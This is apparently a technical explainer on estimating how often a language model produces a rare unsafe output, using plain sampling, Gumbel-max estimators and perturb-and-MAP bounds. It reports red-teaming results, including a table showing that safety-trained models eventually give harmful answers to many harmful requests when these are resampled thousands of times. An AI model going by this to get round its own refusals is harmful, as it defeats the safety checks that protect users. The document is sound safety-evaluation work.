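# Estimating how often a language model emits a rare unsafe output with Gumbel noise and partition-function bounds

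## What is being estimated, and why plain sampling falls short

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and a chatbot built on one answers a prompt by drawing words at random from those probabilities, a piece at a time. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and a model that nearly always refuses a dangerous request may still comply on rare occasions. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day.

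The obvious way to measure the probability of an unsafe output is to run the model many times and count, but a rare output takes a very large number of runs to measure this way. Statisticians have other ways to estimate the sum of a huge number of small weights. One adds random numbers from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithms of the weights and finds the largest result, which turns the sum into a search for a maximum. Another computes lower and upper bounds on the sum. Researchers mostly use these methods on partition functions, the sums that raw weights are divided by to give probabilities. Whether the methods also work for unsafe outputs depends on which sum is unknown for a language model.

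### From tokens to the unsafe probability

A language model works in tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary V. Given a prompt x and whatever tokens it has already produced, the model computes a probability for every token in V, and these probabilities add up to 1. The decoder, the routine that runs the model, draws one token, appends it and repeats, until it draws a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit L. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities along the way:

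p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) give a toy example in which the first word is "The" with probability 0.04, "best" follows with probability 0.13, and the text then ends with probability 0.22. The response "The best" therefore has probability 0.04 · 0.13 · 0.22 = 0.001144.

Most systems also have a temperature setting, τ. The decoder raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values shift weight towards the most likely tokens. With two candidate tokens at 99% and 1%, a temperature of 0.7 cuts the unlikely one to about 0.14%. In the limit of zero, the decoder always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Unsafe answers from a well-trained model tend to start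 with an unlikely token, so the quantity being estimated changes with the temperature.

The judge is whatever decides if a response counts as unsafe. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), it can be a list of banned words, a trained neural network or a human moderator, as long as the method can query it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that comes with StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. The classifier scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or above count as harmful. Because the judge's labels define which responses are unsafe, that definition includes any mistakes the judge makes.

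The unsafe set B is the set of all responses to the given prompt that the judge labels unsafe. The unsafe probability is the total probability of that set:

P(B) = Σ p(y | x), summed over all y in B.

The probability of an unsafe output is specific to a particular prompt, model, temperature and judge, and rewording the prompt can change it by orders of magnitude. Anyone with the model's weights could in principle compute it exactly by listing every response, running the judge on each and adding up the probabilities of the unsafe ones. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 100 tokens per response, the list would have about 10⁵⁰⁰ entries, far too many to check.

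### Partition functions, full and restricted

Sums of this kind also arise for three switches in a row, each either 0 or 1. Suppose a configuration's weight starts at 1 and doubles for every neighbouring pair that agrees, so 000 has weight 4, 001 has weight 2 and 010 has weight 1. The weights of all eight configurations add up to 18. This total is called the partition function and is usually written Z. Dividing a configuration's weight by Z gives its probability, which is 4/18 for 000. A sum over only some of the configurations is a restricted partition function. For the three configurations with exactly one switch on, it is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, so the probability that exactly one switch is on is 5/18.

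The switches form a small graphical model. *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (Peyrard, Cros and colleagues, 2015) defines a graphical model as a joint probability over many variables written as a product of factors, each involving only some of the variables, divided by Z. Drawing a line between any two variables that share a factor gives a graph, whose shape largely determines whether computing Z is feasible. In the row of switches, fixing the middle one makes the two ends independent, so each end contributes 2 + 1 = 3, and Z = 2 · 3 · 3 = 18 without listing every combination. A row of n switches takes about n such steps instead of a sum of 2ⁿ terms. For other graphs, the difficulty depends on treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. The time this kind of elimination takes grows linearly with the number of variables but exponentially with the treewidth.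 Computing Z for arbitrary graphs is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) explains that any algorithm's worst-case running time must therefore grow faster than every polynomial in the size of the graph, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP.

A language model's partition function is 1, so nobody needs to compute it, even though the model's treewidth would suggest that computing it is hopeless. The treewidth is as large as it can be because each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so every position shares a factor with every other. The partition function is 1 because the factors are already probabilities. With the first L − 1 tokens fixed, the last factor sums to 1 over all possible last tokens and drops out. The same argument then removes each earlier factor, back to the prompt. Peyrard and colleagues note in passing that "trivially Z=1" for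 any model built out of conditional probabilities in this way.

Without a length limit, a model can assign some of its probability to responses that never end. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* constructs a two-letter model in which the letter b can only be followed by another b. Every next-letter distribution sums to 1, but the total probability of all finite strings is only 1/3. Limiting responses to L tokens, and counting cut-off responses as responses, removes the problem.

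The sum no longer collapses when it runs over B alone. Summing over the last token now gives the probability that the prefix ends up as an unsafe response, which differs from prefix to prefix, and there are up to |V|^(L−1) prefixes. Since the full partition function is 1, the restricted one equals P(B), which is still unknown, so knowing the full one doesn't help compute it. Subtracting the safe part from 1 doesn't help either, because recovering a P(B) of one in a million to within 10% would require the safe part to be correct to seven decimal places.

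Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) use a slightly more general form of the same sum in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They multiply the model's probability for each response by a non-negative score, called a potential, and add up the products over all responses. They call the total a partition function and note that it is intractable and specific to each prompt. If the potential is 1 for unsafe responses and 0 for the rest, the total is P(B).

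*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives two separate reasons why the restricted sum is hard to compute. The first is the model's distribution over responses. Even the probability that a response of fixed length ends in the word "love" requires a sum over roughly all possible responses, although checking the condition is trivial. If tokens were independent, one could read that probability off directly, but such a model would write nonsense. The second reason applies when the judge is a neural network. Ahmed and colleagues know of no efficient way to update such a judge's output on a prefix when one more token arrives, so it has to process the whole text again. A simpler judge would not remove the first difficulty, and the exact sum is still intractable in general even when the judge is just a list of banned words.

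### What plain sampling costs

Plain sampling avoids the sum. It draws n responses from the model, has the judge label each one, and reports X/n, where X is the number of unsafe responses. This estimate is unbiased whatever the size of the vocabulary or the structure of the judge, but it varies widely when unsafe responses are rare. The count X has mean nP(B) and, when P(B) is small, a standard deviation close to the square root of that mean. The relative error is therefore about 1/√(nP(B)), which depends only on the expected number of unsafe responses. Getting the error down to 10% requires an expected 100 unsafe responses. At P(B) = 10⁻⁶, that means sampling 100 million responses for a single prompt, or 20 billion tokens at 200 tokens per response.

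That 10% is one standard error. A 10% margin at 95% confidence requires almost four times as many samples, or 380 million according to McGrath and Burke (2021) in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*. They consider relative margins between 10% and 50% reasonable, and a 50% margin requires 15 million samples. They also show why the margin has to be relative. Six million samples are enough for an absolute margin of 0.0004 at any probability, but if the probability is one in a million, the resulting interval runs from 0 to about 0.0004, some 400 times the probability itself. However, their sample-size formula requires a guess at the probability that the tester is trying to find.

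In real experiments, plain sampling becomes imprecise well before the probability falls to one in a million. Liu and colleagues drew 1,048,576 stories from a small story-writing model to get a reference value for one prompt, and estimated the probability of a toxic story at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. That estimate rests on 13 toxic stories, so its relative standard error is about 28%, even though the model is small enough to make a million samples practical.

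With so few hits the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" is unreliable, and the standard replacement is the Clopper-Pearson interval. After x hits in n draws, its lower end is the probability at which x or more hits would occur with chance α/2, and its upper end is the probability at which x or fewer hits would occur with chance α/2. In closed form the ends are quantiles of the Beta distribution:

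lower = Beta(α/2; x, n − x + 1), upper = Beta(1 − α/2; x + 1, n − x).

The interval covers the true value with probability at least 1 − α for every n and every P(B). It is somewhat wider than necessary, and in McGrath and Burke's comparison at a 40% relative margin, it needs about 40% more samples than the textbook interval. For the 13 toxic stories, the 95% interval runs from about 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the upper end is about three times the lower. With a more typical budget of 10,000 draws, ten hits give an interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³.

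The most common outcome with a well-trained model is no hits, which makes the lower end of the interval zero. If the true probability were p, a run of n clean responses would have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives the one-sided upper limit 1 − α^(1/n), which Carter and Woolson (2004) derive in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* for small drug trials in which no patient has suffered the side effect. At 95% confidence, the limit is very nearly 3/n. Drug-safety specialists know this as the rule of 3, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use when a side effect never appeared during a drug's development. (The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval uses α/2 instead of α, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n.) So 10,000 clean responses support only the claim that P(B) is below 3 in 10,000. Lowering the limit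 to one in a million takes about three million clean responses.

The lower limit stays at zero until the first harmful response and then jumps. Nazeri and colleagues show this for one prompt and one model at 99% confidence. At temperature 0.7 they saw no harmful responses, so the lower limit stayed at zero. At temperature 1.0 they saw four, and the interval jumped upwards at each one. A tester who had tried only temperature 0.7 would have had no evidence that the model could produce the harmful answer.

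### Ten thousand answers to the same question

To see how often this matters for models that people use, Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT to five safety-trained open-weight models, without jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's training). For each request, they recorded one greedy answer and 10,000 sampled answers at temperature 1.0, which comes to over three million responses per model. The table gives the share of requests with at least one answer that the judge scored as harmful.

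| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy column is close to what a conventional safety test reports, and it looks reassuring for four of the five models. But it gives very little information about P(B), because a greedy answer is a single response and the unsafe probability is spread over all the others. Even the ranking of the models can change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more requests with more than about 1,000 answers per request.

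The right-hand column also needs care, because one harmful answer in 10,000 is weak evidence about the size of P(B), and a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce many such hits by itself. Requests without a hit aren't necessarily safe either. If P(B) is one in 10,000, a run of 10,000 samples will include at least one unsafe response 63% of the time. The chance falls to 10% if P(B) is one in 100,000, and to 1% if it is one in a million. For Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B, roughly three quarters or more of the requests had no hits, and for each of these the experiment gives only an upper limit on P(B), about 3 in 10,000. Some of the true values may be far smaller. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws from a deliberately unsafe variant of the model and reweights the results, to estimate P(B) for one request to Llama-3.1-8B at 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. At that rate,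 plain sampling would need about seven million responses, on average, for each hit.

Plain sampling's estimate X/n also ignores the exact probability p(y | x), which the model has already computed for each response it draws. A response that the judge flags adds one to the count whether its probability is 10⁻³ or 10⁻³⁰. The Gumbel methods start from these probabilities.

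## The Gumbel-max identity, applied to the set of unsafe outputs

If independent Gumbel noise is added to each response's log-probability, the average of the highest total equals the logarithm of the sum of the probabilities, plus a known constant. This is the Gumbel-max identity, often called the Gumbel trick. If the search covers only unsafe responses, the sum is P(B), the probability that the model emits an unsafe response.

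### The identity and its proof

The bonuses come from the Gumbel distribution, which hydrologists use for quantities such as the highest river level in a year. A standard Gumbel variable G has

P(G ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)).

To draw a standard Gumbel variable, a program takes a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes −ln(−ln U). The mean is about 0.577 (Euler's constant) and the standard deviation is π/√6, about 1.28. Adding a constant μ gives a Gumbel variable with location μ and the same shape. The lower tail falls off much faster than the upper one. A value below −3 turns up about twice in a billion draws, but the chance of exceeding a large x is roughly e^(−x), so about one draw in a million exceeds 13.8. A response with probability one in a million has a log-probability of about −13.8, and the slow upper tail lets such a response have the highest total at the right frequency when Gumbel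 noise is added to each response's log-probability.

Suppose each configuration y has a positive weight w(y), and let Z be the sum of the weights. Each configuration also gets an independent standard Gumbel variable G(y), which is added to its log weight to give V(y) = ln w(y) + G(y). The identity has two parts. The largest V(y) is a Gumbel variable with location ln Z, the log partition function. The configuration that attains this maximum, called the argmax, is an exact sample from the distribution w(y)/Z and is independent of the maximum's value.

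Hazan and Jaakkola (2012), in *On the Partition Function and Random Maximum A-Posteriori Perturbations*, prove the first part in two lines. The total V(y) stays below t with probability exp(−w(y)e^(−t)). The maximum stays below t only if every total does, and since the noise is independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(max V ≤ t) = Π exp(−w(y)e^(−t)) = exp(−Z e^(−t)).

The right-hand side is the distribution function of a Gumbel variable with location ln Z. The sum Z appears because multiplying the exponentials adds the weights in their exponents.

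The second part takes one more step, which Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*, write out in full. For y to be the argmax at height t, V(y) must equal t and every other total must lie below it. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second gives

w(y) e^(−t) · exp(−Z e^(−t)) = [w(y)/Z] · [Z e^(−t) exp(−Z e^(−t))].

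The first bracket doesn't depend on t, and the second, which is the density of the maximum, doesn't depend on y. So the argmax is y with probability w(y)/Z, independently of the maximum.

Suppose a model has only three possible responses to a prompt: a refusal, a short unsafe answer and a long unsafe answer. The table shows one round of noise.

| Response | Probability | ln p | Random U | Gumbel noise | Total |
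|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | −0.105 | 0.30 | −0.186 | −0.291 |
| Short unsafe answer | 0.08 | −2.526 | 0.70 | 1.031 | −1.495 |
| Long unsafe answer | 0.02 | −3.912 | 0.60 | 0.672 | −3.240 |

The refusal has the highest total, so it is the sample for this round. In a second round with U equal to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.40, the totals are −1.203, −0.275 and −3.825, so the sample is the short unsafe answer. Over many rounds, the refusal has the highest total 90% of the time, the short unsafe answer 8% and the long one 2%.

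Much of the early interest in this result came from researchers studying human choice. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the ratio of two options' probabilities of being chosen should not depend on which other options are available, which leads to choice probabilities of the form w(y)/Z. An older theory, by Louis Thurstone, held that people pick the option with the highest value after some random disturbance. John Yellott showed in 1977 that with three or more options and independent disturbances of the same shape, the two theories agree only if the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution. The economist Daniel McFadden built the same assumption into models of everyday decisions, such as how people travel to work. All of this work focused on the argmax, whereas the maximum is the useful part for estimating P(B).

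### Searching only among unsafe responses

For a language model, the weights are the probabilities p(y | x), written p(y) from here on, which sum to 1. The maximum over all responses is therefore a Gumbel variable with location ln 1 = 0 for every model and prompt, so measuring it gives no information about either. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) uses this fact to set the starting value of a sampling algorithm for text.

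The proof never used the whole set, however. Maddison, Tarlow and Minka (2014), in *A\* Sampling*, state both halves of the identity for any subset of the configurations, and the unsafe set is one such subset. Taking the maximum over B alone gives

max over B of [ln p(y) + G(y)] ~ Gumbel with location ln P(B),

and the argmax over B is a sample from the model's unsafe responses, each with probability p(y)/P(B). The judge's only role is to decide which responses take part. In what follows, "perturbed maximum" means this maximum over B.

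In the three-response example, P(B) is 0.10, so the perturbed maximum has location ln 0.10 = −2.303 and mean −1.725. The first round in the table gave −1.495. Subtracting 0.577 and taking the exponential gives an estimate of 0.126. This is close to 0.10 largely by luck, since a single perturbed maximum has a standard deviation of 1.28. The same calculation for the second round gives 0.43.

The refusal won the first round overall, so plain sampling would have recorded just one more safe response. But that round also has a maximum over B, and how far it falls below zero depends on the total probability of the unsafe responses. Every round therefore yields a usable number as long as B isn't empty, which removes the problem of runs with no hits.

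With Gumbel noise, the distribution of the maximum over unsafe responses depends on their total probability P(B), even if the most likely one is a tiny part of that total. For example, suppose two models both have an unsafe probability of one in a million. In the first, a single unsafe response has all of it. In the second, 10²⁰ unsafe responses have a probability of 10⁻²⁶ each. Without noise, the maximum of ln p(y) is −13.8 for the first model and −59.9 for the second. With noise, each response gets an independent Gumbel draw, and the largest of 10²⁰ draws is itself a Gumbel variable with location ln 10²⁰ = 46.05. Adding 46.05 to −59.87 gives −13.82, the same location as for the first model. This works only if each response has its own independent draw. Schemes that need less computation because they use one variable per position and token lose this property and yield bounds.

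### The same thing as a race

Each total V(y) can be converted to a time T(y) = e^(−V(y)) = −ln(U)/p(y), so the output with the highest total has the shortest time. T(y) is an exponential waiting time with rate p(y), so it exceeds t with probability e^(−p(y)t) and has mean 1/p(y). In the first round of the example, the times are 1.34 for the refusal, 4.46 for the short unsafe answer and 25.5 for the long one.

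Huijben and colleagues illustrate the race with a scientific poster that attracts an average of eight students and two professors an hour. Visitors therefore arrive at an average of ten an hour, and the first is a student with probability 8/10. The first visitor's arrival time is independent of whether that visitor is a student, just as the maximum is independent of the argmax.

The result for unsafe responses now takes one line. No unsafe response has arrived by time t if each of them is still on its way, which has probability

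Π e^(−p(y)t) = e^(−P(B)t), with the product taken over all y in B.

So the time T of the first unsafe arrival is exponentially distributed with rate P(B) and mean 1/P(B). We can therefore estimate P(B) by estimating the rate from a set of these waiting times.

*A Poisson process model for Monte Carlo* (Maddison, 2016) continues the race after the first arrival, so that the arrivals form an endless stream of independent samples. Applied to a language model, each response y arrives repeatedly at rate p(y). These rates add up to 1, so on average one response arrives per unit of time. Each arrival is an ordinary draw from the model, so the process is plain sampling with random pauses, and T is the time of the first unsafe response. If P(B) is one in a million, that takes about a million responses on average. The identity implies that an algorithm could obtain T by solving an optimisation problem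 instead of sampling until an unsafe response arrives.

### Two estimators and an exact interval

Solving that problem M times, with fresh noise each time, gives perturbed maxima V₁, …, V_M and arrival times Tᵢ = e^(−Vᵢ).

One estimator of ln P(B) is the average of the M maxima minus 0.577. It is unbiased because each maximum has mean ln P(B) + 0.577. Its standard error is 1.28/√M nats. An error of 1 nat, the unit of natural logarithms, is a factor of about 2.7 in P(B). With M = 100, the standard error is 0.128 nats, or roughly 13% in P(B).

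The other estimator uses the times:

estimate of P(B) = (M − 1) / (T₁ + … + T_M).

The estimator (M − 1)/ΣT is unbiased for P(B), because the sum of M exponential times with rate P(B) has a gamma distribution, for which the mean of 1/ΣT is P(B)/(M − 1). Its relative standard error is 1/√(M − 2), or 10.1% for M = 100, and no other unbiased estimator based on the same times has a smaller variance. The reciprocal of the average waiting time, M/ΣT, is too high on average by a factor of M/(M − 1), because unusually short waits raise the reciprocal more than unusually long ones lower it.

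*Fast Gumbel-Max Sketch and its Applications* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same formula in a database setting and credits it to Lemiesz. The formula is used there to add up the weights of the distinct items in a stream, such as the total size of the company names in a table of orders, counting each name once. An item gets the same random number each time it appears, so repeats can't change the minimum. The database stores only M minimum times, and it combines the records of two servers by keeping the smaller time in each position.

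The times also give an exact confidence interval, which engineers have long used for the failure rates of components. Treibergs (2011), in *Failure Time Example*, shows that twice the rate multiplied by one exponential waiting time follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. Adding M independent times adds their degrees of freedom, so 2·P(B)·ΣT is chi-square with 2M degrees of freedom. Writing χ²(q) for the q-quantile of that distribution, the interval with coverage 1 − α is

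from χ²(α/2) / (2ΣT) to χ²(1 − α/2) / (2ΣT).

For M = 100 and 95% coverage, the two quantiles are 162.7 and 241.1, so the interval runs from 81.4/ΣT to 120.5/ΣT around an estimate of 99/ΣT. The coverage holds for every M without a normal approximation, but with a single maximum the upper end of the interval is about 146 times the lower end.

| Exact maxima, M | Standard error of the log-scale average | Relative error of (M − 1)/ΣT | 95% interval, as multiples of the estimate |
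|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 nats | 35% | 0.53 to 1.90 |
| 100 | 0.13 nats | 10% | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 nats | 3% | 0.94 to 1.06 |

The table has no column for P(B) because its entries do not depend on P(B). Each T has the same distribution as E/P(B), where E is an exponential variable with rate 1. Substituting this into the second estimator gives P(B) · (M − 1)/ΣE, so the ratio of the estimate to the truth is (M − 1)/ΣE. On the log scale, changing P(B) shifts every maximum by the same amount without changing their spread.

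If P(B) = 10⁻³, for instance, the perturbed maxima have a mean of −6.3 and a standard deviation of 1.28, and the first unsafe arrival comes at time 1,000 on average. If P(B) = 10⁻¹², the mean of the maxima falls to −27.1, their standard deviation stays the same, and the mean arrival time rises to 10¹². In both cases, estimating P(B) from 100 exact maxima gives an error of 10% using the arrival times and 13% using their logs. Plain sampling would need 100,000 responses for a 10% error in the first case and 10¹⁴ in the second.

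The continuing race explains why the number 100 appears in both methods. Plain sampling reaches a 10% error after about 100 unsafe responses, and 100 exact maxima are the waiting times for 100 unsafe responses. One maximum therefore gives about as much information as one unsafe response, so any saving in computation has to come from reaching unsafe responses faster.

The precision also doesn't depend on how the unsafe probability is divided among responses. *Lost Relatives of the Gumbel Trick* (Balog, Tripuraneni and colleagues, 2017) points out that the properties of such estimators depend only on the true sum, because their only input is a set of independent draws from a distribution whose one parameter is that sum. This is useful in a safety test because nobody knows in advance whether a model's unsafe probability is concentrated in a few stock answers or spread across many variants. The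 property holds only for exact maxima.

### A family of related estimators

Averaging V and averaging T are both cases of a more general method described by Balog and colleagues, which averages some function g(T) over the M rounds and works back from that average to the sum. This is possible whenever the mean of g(T) is a known function of the rate. The Gumbel trick uses g(T) = −ln T − 0.577, whose mean is the logarithm of the rate. The Exponential trick uses g(T) = T, whose mean is one over the rate. Other powers of T give the Weibull tricks (positive powers) and the Fréchet tricks (powers between −1 and 0), named after the distributions that result. All of these tricks use the same perturbed maxima, so switching between them takes almost no extra computation.

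For large M, the squared relative error of each estimator is close to a constant divided by M. The table below gives the constant for a few of these estimators, calculated from the general formulas in Balog and colleagues, and the number of maxima needed for a 10% error.

| Quantity averaged | Name | Constant | Maxima for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Exponential | 1 | 100 |
| √T | Weibull, power 1/2 | 1.09 | 109 |
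| T² | Weibull, power 2 | 1.25 | 125 |
| −ln T | Gumbel | 1.64 | 164 |
| T^(−1/4) | Fréchet, power −1/4 | 2.89 | 289 |

The Exponential trick's power gives the smallest constant. As the power approaches zero, the constant tends to π²/6 ≈ 1.64, the value for the Gumbel trick, which lies between the Weibull and Fréchet groups.

For finite M, the errors of the two main estimators have exact formulas. At M = 100, exponentiating the Gumbel trick's estimate to give P(B) has a relative root-mean-square error of 13.1%. The Exponential trick in the form M/ΣT has an error of 10.3%, which correcting the bias reduces to the 10.1% above. With one or two maxima, both estimators of the sum have infinite variance. Balog and colleagues find that the Exponential trick has the lower error for every M from 3 upwards, and that as M grows it needs about 39% fewer maxima for the same accuracy. It is also better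 for estimating the logarithm of the sum, except when M is 1, and a bias correction removes that exception. In a regression problem where an exact search supplied the maxima, it needed up to 40% fewer of them.

The rate can also be estimated with Bayesian inference. With a prior proportional to one over the rate, which gives every order of magnitude equal weight, the posterior after M observed times is a gamma distribution with mean M/ΣT. This mean is the Exponential trick's estimate before bias correction. The middle 95% of the posterior is the same as the frequentist chi-square interval.

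Two other members of the family are less suited to unsafe outputs. The Pareto trick averages e^T, and this average is finite only when the sum being estimated exceeds 1. Here the sum is P(B), a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. The Tail trick uses only whether T exceeded a fixed time t. Its constant is 1.54 at best, but reaching that requires setting t to about 1.6/P(B), and P(B) is unknown. If t is much too short, nearly every T exceeds it, and the squared relative error becomes 1/(M·t·P(B)), the same as plain sampling with M·t responses.

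The Gumbel trick still has some advantages. Its standard error in nats depends only on M, and because its noise is added to the log-weights, proofs about noise that takes less computation are simpler. The ranking of the tricks can also change when the search for the maximum is unreliable. Balog and colleagues tested this with 100 maxima from an approximate search that could miss the true maximum with a set probability. The Exponential trick stayed close to the best choice when misses were rare, but a power between 0 and 1 had a lower error when they were more common. This is probably because a miss makes T too large, and a few large values affect an average of T more than an average of ln T.

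### The condition: someone has to find each maximum

All the error figures above assume that an algorithm finds the true maximum over B every time. The direct way to do this is to draw one Gumbel variable for every unsafe response and compare all the totals, but anyone who could do that could also add up the probabilities directly, without the noise. For n items and M maxima, the direct method takes on the order of M·n steps, while Zhang and colleagues' algorithm takes about M ln M + n. Their algorithm still has to visit each item once, which is feasible for a database but not for a list of responses that can have 10⁵⁰⁰ entries.

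The identity could be useful in practice because finding the single best configuration of a graphical model can be easy even when summing over all of them is hard. Finding the best configuration is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference, and an algorithm that does it is a MAP solver. In 2011, George Papandreou and Alan Yuille proposed adding random noise to a model and passing it to a MAP solver, an approach now known as perturb-and-MAP. They used the argmax to draw samples, and Hazan and Jaakkola then pointed out that the value of the maximum could approximate or bound the partition function. Their examples include models in which neighbouring variables tend to agree, like the switches in the earlier example, where graph cuts find the best configuration efficiently. But MAP inference is NP-hard in general, and they note that even when it is easy, giving every configuration its own noise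 takes exponential computation. Independent noise for each configuration also destroys the structure that makes these solvers fast. Most later work therefore uses far fewer noise variables and accepts bounds in place of the exact identity.

Maddison and colleagues instead kept the exact noise but avoided drawing all of it. Their algorithm first draws the largest noise value for the whole space, then the largest values for smaller and smaller regions, and it discards any region whose upper bound falls below the best total found so far. It finds the exact maximum, even for continuous distributions, which have infinitely many points. Its speed depends on the quality of the bounds. They prove that with only one bound for the entire space, its running time is the same as that of ordinary rejection sampling, which draws candidates and throws away the unsuitable ones.

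For unsafe outputs, rejection sampling means drawing responses from the model until the judge flags one, which takes an average of 1/P(B) draws per maximum. At P(B) = 10⁻¹², a hundred maxima would take 10¹⁴ responses, the same number as plain sampling. To need fewer, a search must rule out large groups of responses without generating and judging each one.

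## Bounds from cheaper noise: one Gumbel variable per position and token

Exact Gumbel noise takes one random number per response, or about 10⁵⁰⁰ for responses of 100 tokens. *Perturb-and-MAP Random Fields* (Papandreou and Yuille, 2011) greatly reduces this number by adding noise to the separate terms that make up a configuration's score. Applied to text, the simplest version draws one Gumbel variable for each pair of position and token, so every response with "the" at position 7 gets the same random number for that token. A response's total noise is the sum of the numbers for its tokens. For 100 positions and 100,000 tokens, this takes 10 million random numbers, which fit easily in memory.

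However, the noise is no longer independent across responses. Two responses with the same tokens in half their positions also share half their noise, so the proof of the identity fails. We can still derive upper and lower bounds on the partition function.

### The upper bound

It is convenient to subtract 0.577 from every Gumbel variable so that its mean is zero. Write γᵢ(yᵢ) for the noise on token yᵢ at position i. For responses of two tokens with weights w(y₁, y₂), Hazan and Jaakkola start by applying the identity to one position at a time. With the first token fixed, the average over γ₂ of the best score equals the logarithm of the sum over second tokens. These logarithms then act as log-weights for the first token, and a second use of the identity gives

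ln Z = E₁ max over y₁ of { E₂ max over y₂ of [ln w(y₁, y₂) + γ₁(y₁) + γ₂(y₂)] },

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over the noise at each position. This is still exact, and it uses only per-position noise. But the inner average has to be computed separately for every first token, and with L positions the innermost one has to be computed for every prefix of L − 1 tokens. Hazan and Jaakkola point out that this is just as expensive as the original identity.

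The saving comes from moving all the averages to the front, so that one search covers all positions at once. This can only raise the result. Suppose two coins each pay 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Whichever coin a player picks in advance, the average payoff is 1/2. A player who sees both coins land before picking gets 3/4 on average. In the same way, a solver that sees the noise at every position before choosing the first token can pick a first token that leads to lucky later ones. The result for L positions is

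ln Z ≤ E max over y of [ln w(y) + γ₁(y₁) + … + γ_L(y_L)].

The bound applies to unsafe outputs if we give every safe response a weight of zero, and therefore a log-weight of minus infinity. The maximum is then over the set B of unsafe responses alone, and the right-hand side is an upper bound on ln P(B).

An example with two switches shows when the bound is loose. If all four settings have weight 1, then Z = 4. The best setting of each switch doesn't depend on the other, so the maximum splits into two separate maxima, each with an average of ln 2, and the bound is ln 4, which is exact. If only the settings 00 and 11 have weight 1 and the other two have weight 0, then Z = 2 and ln Z = 0.693. The maximum is now the larger of two sums of two Gumbel variables each, and its average is exactly 1. The bound is therefore too high by 0.307 nats, which overestimates Z by a factor of e/2, or about 1.36.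 Below, "slack" means the amount by which the bound exceeds ln Z.

Hazan and Jaakkola also allow noise on groups of positions, with one variable for each combination of tokens in the group. Groups may overlap, as long as every position belongs to at least one. A single group containing every position recovers the exact identity, but the number of variables then grows exponentially with the number of positions.

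### Sampling with restarts

The slack also determines the speed of a sampling method. *On Sampling from the Gibbs Distribution with Random Maximum A-Posteriori Perturbations* (Hazan, Maji and Jaakkola, 2013) builds an exact sampler from the upper bound. Let U be the bound for all configurations, and let U(y₁) be the corresponding bound once the first value is fixed to y₁, with noise only on the remaining positions. The sampler picks y₁ with probability exp(U(y₁) − U). These probabilities sum to at most 1, by the same exchange of averages and maxima. With the leftover probability, the sampler restarts from the first position. Otherwise it keeps y₁ and treats the second position the same way.

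When an attempt reaches the end, the intermediate bounds cancel, so the probability that it produces a particular configuration y is w(y)/e^U. This is proportional to the weight of y, so the finished samples have exactly the right distribution. An attempt succeeds with probability Z/e^U, so the average number of attempts is e^(U − ln Z), the exponential of the slack. In the example with 00 and 11, an attempt produces each configuration with probability 1/e, or 0.368, and leads to a restart with probability 0.264.

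If this sampler worked for a language model, it would produce unsafe responses in their natural proportions without first producing a long run of safe ones. Plain sampling takes 1/P(B) attempts per unsafe response, so the sampler needs fewer attempts whenever the slack is below −ln P(B), which is 13.8 nats for a probability of one in a million. But each attempt takes far more computation, because the sampler needs a bound for every candidate token at every position, and each bound is an average over many searches.

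### How many solves the average takes

The bound is an average over the noise, so estimating it requires solving the perturbed problem M times and averaging the results. With exact noise, each maximum has a standard deviation of 1.28 nats, whatever the length of the response. With per-position noise, the standard deviation can grow with the length. If B contains a single 100-token response, the perturbed maximum is its log-probability plus 100 Gumbel variables, and its standard deviation is 12.8 nats. The estimate is still unbiased, but reaching a given accuracy takes 100 times as many solves as with exact noise.

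Orabona, Hazan and colleagues (2013), in *On Measure Concentration of Random Maximum A-Posteriori Perturbations*, prove that the spread can't grow much faster than this. Although there are millions of noise variables, only the L variables on the winning configuration affect the maximum at any moment. Raising one of those by a small amount raises the maximum by the same amount, and small changes to the others do nothing. From this they derive a variance of at most 4L, against 1.64L for a single response. They also show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of M solves is within

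max{ (20/M)·ln(2/δ), √( (20L/M)·ln(2/δ) ) }

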